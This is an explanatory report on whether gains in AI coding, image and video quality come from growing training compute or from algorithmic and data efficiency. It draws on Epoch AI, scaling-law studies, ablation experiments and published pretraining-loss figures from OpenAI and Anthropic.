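# Do gains in AI coding, image and video quality depend on datacenter-scale compute, or can efficiency alone sustain them?

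## What do "compute" and "efficiency" mean in this question?

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, code, images or video on request. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, write code. Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which work differently. Both learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and this learning takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The code has become more reliable and the pictures more realistic each year. Over the same years, developers bought far more computing power and found better methods and data, so the record alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

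One view is that AI progress comes mostly from computing power. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, finds that the computing used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It argues that new algorithms matter mainly because they let developers put more computing to use. The report acknowledges that this is a key uncertainty, and that AI could improve faster than it predicts if computing power is not the bottleneck. Others think better methods and data could produce much further progress on their own. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each side counts as "compute" and "efficiency".

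### Chips, FLOP and datacenters

"Compute" is shorthand for computing power. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 1e25 FLOP means a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

AI chips perform huge numbers of these operations at the same time. Nvidia's H100 is the chip usually used for comparison. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the peak speed of a chip in this class at 9.89e14 FLOP per second. Training jobs get only part of that because chips sit idle while data arrives or other chips finish. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% of peak speed for the main stage of training. At 30%, a single chip would need more than a thousand years to perform 1e25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips would need about 39 days, and renting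 them at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume would cost roughly $14 million to $28 million.

This is why AI training happens in datacenters, which are buildings or groups of neighbouring buildings full of such chips. The largest that Epoch AI currently tracks is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Its computing hardware can draw an estimated 1,246 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Colossus 2's chips add up to about 1.475 million "H100-equivalents", a unit Epoch AI defines as the peak performance of one H100. By the same arithmetic as before, the whole site could perform 1e25 FLOP in a little over six hours. In practice, a site like this is rarely used for only one job. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic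 and the coding-tool maker Cursor as its users.

### Where the compute goes

People usually use "the compute behind a model" to mean its training compute, the FLOP used in the training run that produced it. Developers also use research compute for experiments, for generating artificial training data, and for trial runs of models they never release. Once a model is finished, generating each answer, program, image or clip takes inference compute.

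Final training runs are a small part of what AI companies spend on research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to final training runs. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% for Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Research probably accounts for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big training run does.

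Inference is the other large use of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the development half, they accounted for about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute spending that year. Considering only the size of training runs therefore leaves out most of what the datacenters do.

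### How a language model learns to write code

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a vast body of text and code. To predict the next line of a program well, it has to learn the grammar of the programming language and something of what the program is for. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text or code it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports this loss on the company's own codebase, under the name log-perplexity, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models.

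The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model practises on tasks. In a typical task described in *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026), the model gets a software project in which some tests fail, and tools for reading, changing and running the code. It tries to fix the bug, an automatic grader runs the tests, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful strategies more likely. The model attempts each task more than once so that the attempts can be compared. The comparison provides no information if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, so some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed look for tasks on which at least one attempt in 64 or 128 works. The compute for these attempts costs about $2,400 per task, according to an estimate they cite from Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks. Most of it is used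 to generate answers, which is the same work as inference, but it counts as training compute when it happens inside a model's final run.

RL also made it more useful for a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, as "reasoning" models do. Longer reasoning takes more inference compute. OpenAI points out that reasoning drastically improves what a model can do without lowering its pretraining loss. So a developer can improve results by using more compute on each answer, without increasing pretraining.

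### How a diffusion model makes an image or a clip

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a real image in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict that noise so that it can subtract it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise. The network removes a little of it, guided by the user's text, and repeats this on the result until an image emerges. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, the results lagged behind those of rival methods until *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* appeared in 2020.

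Modern systems save compute by doing this on a compressed version of the image, as *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) explains using the image generator Stable Diffusion. *SDiT* (2026) describes the usual pipeline today. Random noise in the compressed space goes into a transformer (the network design that language models also use) along with the text. The transformer removes the noise over repeated passes, and a decoder turns the result into a full picture. Video works in much the same way, but the model has to produce many consistent frames. The network runs again at every step, so inference compute grows with the number of steps, as well as with the size of the picture and the length of the clip. An obvious way to save compute is therefore to use fewer steps, and step distillation trains a model to produce its output in a few steps instead of dozens.

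### What an efficiency gain is

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), explains the standard measure with a graph. Put training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical one. Any given method traces a rising line, since more compute makes a better model. A better algorithm, or a better-filtered dataset, moves the line to the left. The size of that move is the compute efficiency gain, the factor by which the improvement cuts the training compute needed for the same result. Effective compute then combines the two:

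effective compute = compute efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a developer has enough compute for a training run of 1e25 FLOP and finds a method that is 4 times as efficient. The same run now produces a model as good as the old method would have produced with 4e25 FLOP. Alternatively, the developer can use 2.5e24 FLOP to match the model the old method would have produced with 1e25 FLOP.

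The formula uses one fixed number for the gain, which is right only if the new line runs parallel to the old one, and it may not. Some methods are scale-dependent, helping little in a small run and a great deal in a large one, so a 4-fold gain at 1e25 FLOP is weak evidence of the gain at 1e23. Estimates of the yearly gain are mostly several-fold, with very wide error bars, and tend not to account for this.

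Distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, poses a different problem. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That is roughly a 33-fold gain if only the student is counted, but training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone. The usual practice is to count only the student, which is reasonable for estimating the compute needed to make one more good model once the teacher exists, but misleading for judging whether anyone still needs to train teachers. Ho adds that distillation of this kind reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability but doesn't give the developer capabilities beyond those its largest training run could already reach.

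The word "efficiency" also covers savings that this measure leaves out. A developer can keep its chips busier or train with lower-precision numbers. For 8-bit arithmetic, Denain and Wu raise the assumed peak speed of the same chip by about half, to 1.513e15 FLOP per second. Both methods get more FLOP out of existing hardware without reducing the number of FLOP that a model needs. Cheaper inference is a separate kind of saving, and an important one for video.

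### Three versions of the claim

"Efficiency is enough" can mean at least three things:

- (a) Developers can match today's quality with less compute.
- (b) Developers can reach new quality without larger training runs.
- (c) Developers can reach new quality with total compute held fixed, research and inference included.

People often offer evidence for one of these as evidence for another. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Ho finds this unsurprising given how fast methods improve, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. The result is good evidence for (a), but DeepSeek already knew from o1 that such a model was possible. Denain and Wu make the general point that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders could replicate their results for a fraction of the original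 cost. DeepSeek's success doesn't show whether anyone could have built o1 first on the follower's budget, which is a question about (b) or (c).

GPT-5 is a better case for (b). OpenAI trained it in 2025 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page attributes this to a smaller model that got more of its training after pretraining. Ho also observes that capabilities improved over about a year in which training compute hardly grew. Yet over 2025 OpenAI's total computing capacity grew from an estimated 386,000 H100-equivalents to about 1.7 million. GPT-5 was therefore not developed on a fixed supply of chips, so it can't be used as a case for (c). Epoch expected the dip in training compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more again.

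(c) could hold for a while even if (b) were false, so it is not simply a stricter form of (b). A developer whose stock of chips stopped growing could still make its training runs larger for some time by taking chips away from experiments or from customers. There is a lot to take, since at 30% utilisation OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 comes to about 1.6e28 FLOP a year, enough for some 1,600 runs of 1e25 FLOP. The result would be fewer experiments, or fewer and shorter answers for users, and how much that would hurt depends on how far progress relies on them.

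Later sections specify which version their evidence tests. The evidence on (c) is all indirect, because no leading developer has tested it by ceasing to add chips.

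## How much of the past efficiency gain needed larger training runs?

If the several-fold yearly savings in training compute come from methods that help equally at any size, a developer could stop enlarging its training runs and lose little. But if the methods work better in larger runs, part of the estimated efficiency gain comes from the growth in compute, and that part would stop growing when the runs did. This matters for claims (b) and (c), that developers can reach new quality without larger runs or without more compute of any kind. The measurements below all come from language models, mostly from their pretraining, and none covers image or video generators.

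### The 22,000-fold estimate

The figure that later work argues about comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered the results of about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and an older one called the Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data:

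L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that no model can get below, and the other letters are constants to fit. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. To account for progress, the analysis assumes that each parameter and token counts for more each year, at a steady exponential rate chosen to best fit both old and new models. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months by this estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

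Compounded from 2014 to 2023, that rate gives about a 22,000-fold gain, though later papers usually cite this figure for 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period. So even on this estimate, growth in compute contributed more than better methods did, accounting for a little under two-thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

Ho and colleagues were wary of the number. No model in their data matched another's performance with even 10,000 times less compute. Their preferred formula also assumes that a method helps small and large runs equally. Versions in which the exponents α and β change over time, as they would if a method's benefit depended on scale, fitted the data about as well. Methods had improved as models grew, so Ho and colleagues could not separate the two effects with this data.

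### Why the yearly rates are so uncertain

Researchers usually estimate the yearly efficiency gain in one of two ways, according to Epoch AI's 2026 review of the estimates. The simpler one is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. Usually only a handful of models qualify, and the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that fivefold gain every month for a year would give a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold.

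The other way is a statistical fit like the one above. It needs fewer matching pairs but more assumptions, including that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly bias the result, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Published estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency have error bars that run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. That guess covers all of training, including the stages after pretraining, for which developers publish almost no compute figures. Individual comparisons between models tend to give lower numbers. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.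 That improvement implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

A rate of 10-fold a year also looks odd when applied to specific models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs differ in several ways, but both are Transformers, and it is hard to see where a factor of a million would come from.

### Testing the methods one at a time

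In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They ran ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing its newer components with older ones, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute each older version needed to reach the same loss.

The differences were small. The largest, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalization, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, from after each layer to before it. A newer optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) gave a 1.67-fold gain, a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold. The choice among three common learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

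The savings don't multiply, either. When the team restored four old components together to approximate the original 2017 Transformer, multiplying the separate results gave a predicted 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. The team attributes the gap to old parts performing worse in a modern system than among the parts they came with. Combining individual "compute multipliers" therefore tends to overestimate progress.

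They also compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM, the design that dominated language modelling before it. Together, all the tested changes, including that switch, improved efficiency 7.9-fold in runs of about 1e15 FLOP. For changes they couldn't test, they took estimates from other papers: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold, nearly 300 times less than 22,000.

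Progress in methods has been modest for very small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at perhaps 20-fold at 1e16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law alone would give over ten years.

### A gain that grows with the run

To find the missing factor, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each family:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, 1.9 is the estimated lowest possible loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute rises. The exponent is 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer raised it much more than the changes made to the Transformer since 2017.

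Because the slopes differ, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The compute efficiency gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's, so it grows as about C^0.39, or by a factor of about 2.5 for each tenfold increase in C.

A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting how developers divide training compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a rule, usually named after first author Jared Kaplan, that put most of any extra compute into bigger models. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that developers should also use much more text, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. The two rules perform about equally at 1e20 FLOP, and the newer rule's advantage grows above that.

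Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets. At that scale, the switch to the Transformer gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer and Chinchilla gains, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. Their earlier abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML gave a total of 6,930-fold, so the revision roughly halved the total but barely changed the split. The revised total leaves a factor of about 6.5 of the original 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

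That 88% is the share of the gain that comes from scale-dependent methods. The share that needed larger runs is smaller, because the Transformer already helps in small ones. Comparing the 20-fold gain at 1e16 FLOP with the 3,360-fold gain at 1.3e22 FLOP gives a better estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the first gain is a little over a third of the second, so nearly two-thirds of the gain appeared only because training runs grew by a factor of about a million.

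Josh Tillman's analysis for the research group Forethought, *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), makes the same kind of comparison using the paper's earlier figures. The total gain is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically, and 155-fold if it stays at 1e18 FLOP. By those figures, about half of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, needed larger runs. The switch to the Transformer still accounts for nearly all of the 155-fold gain.

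### How an old method can look like new progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a simple example to explain why earlier estimates missed the effect of scale. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, even though nobody improved the Transformer in between. A fit that assumes the same gain at every scale would still show tenfold algorithmic progress over those seven years.

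The fit by Ho and colleagues could contain this mistake. It gives the Transformer a nearly constant advantage, 6.6-fold at 1e22 FLOP and 7.2-fold at 1e25, where the experiments suggest several hundred-fold. Any further gain the Transformer got from larger runs had to be counted as progress over time, because the fit had no other term for it.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because they assume that mixture-of-experts has a fixed 2-fold advantage. That estimate may be too low. Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a 7-fold advantage at 1e22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold advantage at 1e20 FLOP. Both find that the advantage increases with compute,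 though they disagree about how much. If either is right, the share of the efficiency gain that depends on scale is larger than the paper's figure.

A developer that kept its training runs at today's size would keep its past efficiency gains. A company training at 1e26 FLOP, for example, would still get the full benefit that the Transformer provides at that scale. But that benefit would stop growing automatically once the runs stopped growing, so any further efficiency gain would have to come from new methods or better data.

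### The extrapolation behind the large numbers

The largest gains in this account are calculated, since nobody has trained a large LSTM to check them. Epoch AI reads two points off the experimental curves: the modern Transformer is 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times at 3e16. The gain therefore grew 4.1-fold while compute grew 30-fold, which gives an exponent of

ln(26/6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

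If that exponent holds all the way up, the gain looks like this:

| Training compute | Transformer's gain over the LSTM | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1e15 FLOP | 6.3-fold | fitted to experiments |
| 3e16 FLOP | 26-fold | fitted to experiments |
| 1e18 FLOP | about 110-fold | extrapolated |
| 1e20 FLOP | about 780-fold | extrapolated |
| 1e23 FLOP | about 14,000-fold | extrapolated |

The last row is sensitive to the exponent. The same calculation gives a factor of about 9,000 with an exponent of 0.39, the value from the revised curves. With 0.44 it gives about 20,000, which is close to the figure Epoch AI quotes for the paper's first version.

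The experiments were also small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, the LSTM runs stayed below 1e17 FLOP, and the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Estimating the gain at 1e22 or 1e23 FLOP means extending the LSTM curve by five or six orders of magnitude, and the trend may not stay straight over that range. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they held the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they held the curve's coefficient fixed instead.

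The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers and very few tried to do the same with LSTMs. The team acknowledges that better settings might have given the LSTM a steeper curve, which would shrink the gap.

The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The Transformer's advantage grew within the range the team measured, and the Chinchilla correction rests on separate research at larger scales. But a 500-fold gain and a 30,000-fold gain are both consistent with the evidence.

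### Better data as the rival explanation

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) instead argues that most of the progress came from better training data, based mostly on Millidge's experience in the field. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2, yet it performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what people test models on. The post proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute to see which change matters more.

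Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of that test. They combined one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 1e19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Better data was equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, and better recipes to 3.7 times as much. Using both gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, much less than the 44-fold you get by multiplying the separate gains.

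These models were also small, and better data may matter less in large ones. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen data. A large model can absorb nearly everything, and Patel and Han suspect that for such models a bigger dataset of lower average quality often beats a small clean one repeated dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper that similarly found filtering data helps at low compute but stops being worthwhile at high compute. The recipes may contribute more than a 3.7-fold gain in practice, because many of them are meant to keep very large runs from breaking down, and an experiment with small runs can't measure that benefit.

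Results from a training competition suggest a smaller role for data. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using a fixed dataset and eight H100s. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) combines the speedrun records with the history of GPT-2 and finds an efficiency gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant. Better data quality probably added only 2- to 4-fold in total since 2019. Much of the larger apparent benefit of new datasets comes from training once on more text, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times.

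Part of this dispute comes from the choice of measure. The 22,000-fold estimate is based on how well models predict text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. Training on programming exercises does little to improve those predictions, but it can raise a coding score a great deal. So better data is a weak explanation for the 22,000-fold figure and a much stronger one for rates based on benchmarks, such as the 10-fold guess. Gundlach also finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised benchmarks.

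Epoch AI thinks better data can probably also explain the recent year of progress in which training compute barely grew. A method that helps only in larger runs can't explain that progress. This is encouraging for claim (b), but most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are different selections from the same web archive, and developers can refine a fixed stock of text only so far. To go beyond it, they have to pay experts or generate artificial data. Generating data takes research compute, so it is less clear how much this helps claim (c).

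### The best models and the cheap ones

Experiments with small models can't directly show what drove gains in the best ones. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) instead studied 809 finished models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, into four parts: training compute, progress shared across the industry, the developer's own advantage, and factors specific to that model.

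At the frontier, compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance. Llama 2 70B, the best model early in the period, scored 30.2% after a correction for guessing, and GPT-4.5, the best at the end, scored 84.6%. The estimated increase in compute between them more than explains the improvement, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the regression predicts for an OpenAI model of its size.

Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation. Methods matter much more at lower scores. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. The 50-fold figure ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and distilling it, and counts only the compute used for the smaller model. These declines are good evidence for claim (a), that existing quality can be matched with less compute, but little evidence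 for or against claim (b).

The 80 to 90% figure is less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, so the study relies on an outside estimate of about 4e27 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, all the chips OpenAI is estimated to have had at the start of 2025 would have needed more than a year to perform that many operations. GPT-4.5 came out that February, so the estimate is almost certainly much too high, and this error inflates the share that compute appears to explain.

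Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that scale dominates. The best model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, at about 6e25 FLOP. That figure counts all 671 billion of its parameters, but DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those gives roughly 3e24 FLOP, about 4 times the compute of Llama 2 70B instead of more than 70 times. Larger runs surely explain a good part of the progress up to early 2025, but the study doesn't establish that they explain nearly all of it.

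The study also leaves out reasoning models, which account for much of the progress since. Adding the ten excluded models made scale less important at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. It is not yet known whether the reinforcement learning behind those models depends on scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, since RL needs occasional successes to learn from, but knows of no study that measures the gain at different sizes.

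In the regression, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs was long over by then and the Chinchilla correction was already public, so those two changes can't be inflating this figure as they do the older ones. Mertens and colleagues also checked whether the benefit of extra compute had increased, as it would if developers had found new scale-dependent methods. They found a small increase that could easily be due to chance.

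### Measuring progress every few months

Recent estimates are the relevant ones for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing now. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a version of this question, asking whether AI systems that did AI research themselves could cause runaway progress on a nearly fixed stock of chips. Davidson thinks scale-dependence makes this only slightly less likely, because AI companies probably measure their progress over short periods.

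Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and its next one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. Some of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger. To remove that part, the company would have to use the 2026 methods to train a model with 1e25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that model, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

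The correction is small because the baseline is only a year old. Last year's methods already include the Transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't affect the comparison, and only methods found during the year can inflate the result. With the exponent of 0.42 from the LSTM experiments, a million-fold increase in compute multiplies a method's advantage by about 330, while a 3-fold increase multiplies it by about 1.6. So even if everything a company found in a year were as scale-dependent as the Transformer, a reported 3.3-fold gain would shrink to about 2.1-fold.

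That would be a substantial slowdown, but efficiency would still double every year. The calculation assumes that researchers would keep finding new methods at the same rate without larger runs to try them in, and that companies measure their gains the way Davidson guesses they do. Davidson asks companies to settle the matter by publishing how well this year's methods perform with last year's training compute.

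## What produced the coding gains of 2024 to 2026?

From 2024 to late 2025, the leading models became far better at writing code while their pretraining hardly improved. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning (RL) and from letting models reason for longer before answering. In 2026 pretraining began to improve quickly again, for disputed reasons. Both periods test claim (b), that developers can reach new quality without larger training runs. We have better evidence for these periods than for earlier years because OpenAI and Anthropic have now published how good their base models were, meaning the models after pretraining but before RL.

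### How RL makes a better programmer

A base model can often write a correct program, but not reliably. Suppose it fixes a certain bug in 1 attempt out of 64. That gives RL a success to build on. In a common version of the method, an attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The training program compares each score with the group's average, here 1/64, so the successful attempt is 63/64 above average and each failure is 1/64 below. In proportion to these differences, the program makes the tokens in the successful attempt more probable and the tokens in the failures slightly less probable. Over many thousands of tasks, this strengthens habits that help with programming in general, such as running the code before calling it finished.

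Small changes in reliability make a large difference to long tasks. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it will finish 67% of the time. A model could improve that much by checking its work and undoing its mistakes, without learning any new facts about programming.

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect any of this, because developers measure it before RL starts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists writing code among the things models learn in the RL stage. Even a loss measured after RL would probably miss most of the improvement, because it averages over every token of some existing code, and most of those tokens are routine. Success on a programming task depends on a few decisions and on what the model does after its own errors.

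### Models with the same loss and different scores

OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026 and proposed that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit, partly because it misses the effect of RL.

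To show this, Kaplan compared the losses with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On the public ECI, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at about 162. The table's figures come from Anthropic's post, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The Chinese outlet IT之家 gives the same pairs, with some rounding, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

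| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so you can only compare losses within one company.

The three Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in eight months, yet their losses match to three decimal places, which suggests that they share the same or nearly the same base model. At OpenAI, o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.002 lower. GPT-4.5 clearly had the best base model of the four from OpenAI but scored 12 points less than o3.

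Better pretraining still seems to have helped GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and whose score was 10 points higher. But GPT-4.5 never got the training in long reasoning that o1 and o3 had, so comparing it with o3 means comparing a strong base model with little RL to a weaker one with a lot of it. The same RL applied to GPT-4.5's base model would probably have produced a better model than o3.

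These pairs don't isolate RL either. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits RL with "much of the gain" between GPT-4o and o3. "Much" rather than "all" seems right, because o3 also uses more inference compute on each answer. The developer pays for that extra compute every time someone asks a question.

AECI covers much more than programming, but the evidence specific to code supports the same conclusion, perhaps more strongly. OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own codebase, which shows how well each base model predicts code. GPT-5.2 is clearly better at writing code than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, but the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this loss hardly changed between them. thezvi concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely after pretraining.

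### Did the smaller models lean on a larger one?

The Sonnet models seem to support claim (b), since a mid-sized model kept improving on what appears to be the same pretraining, though a larger training run may have contributed. In December 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished training a bigger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but had not released it. According to this account, quoted in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024), Anthropic used the bigger model to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help grade Sonnet's answers during RL. If Anthropic could move most of a large model's ability into a smaller one, it had little commercial reason to sell the large one, since it charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

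Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contradicted the story a month later in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that the training of 3.5 Sonnet had not involved a larger or more expensive model. His denial doesn't clearly cover the improved version of October 2024, which people call 3.6. If SemiAnalysis was right about that version, some of the Sonnet gain depended on a larger training run that isn't counted in the model's own training compute.

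### The speed-up that began in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI scores has been nearly twice as fast since April 2024. That date roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, scored about 4 points higher. GPT-5, released less than 14 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored another 20 points higher. This comparison exaggerates the change, because GPT-4 was a big jump that makes the progress just after it look slow.

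The timing alone doesn't prove that RL caused the gains, because *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, identifies three changes within the same few months. Developers used more RL, models spent more compute on each answer, and they started writing out their reasoning. One exception to the speed-up does point to RL. Results on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, improved at the same steady rate throughout. Epoch suggests that developers may not have aimed their RL at working under such tight limits. If so, RL sped up progress on the kinds of programming that models practised and did much less for the rest. However, this evidence comes from one benchmark, and Epoch proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

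A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the recent speed-up from RL could be a one-time effect. RL began with a tiny share of training compute and grew very fast until it approached the amount used for pretraining. The commenter thinks this had almost happened by xAI's Grok 4. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute. On this view, RL's catch-up moves the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

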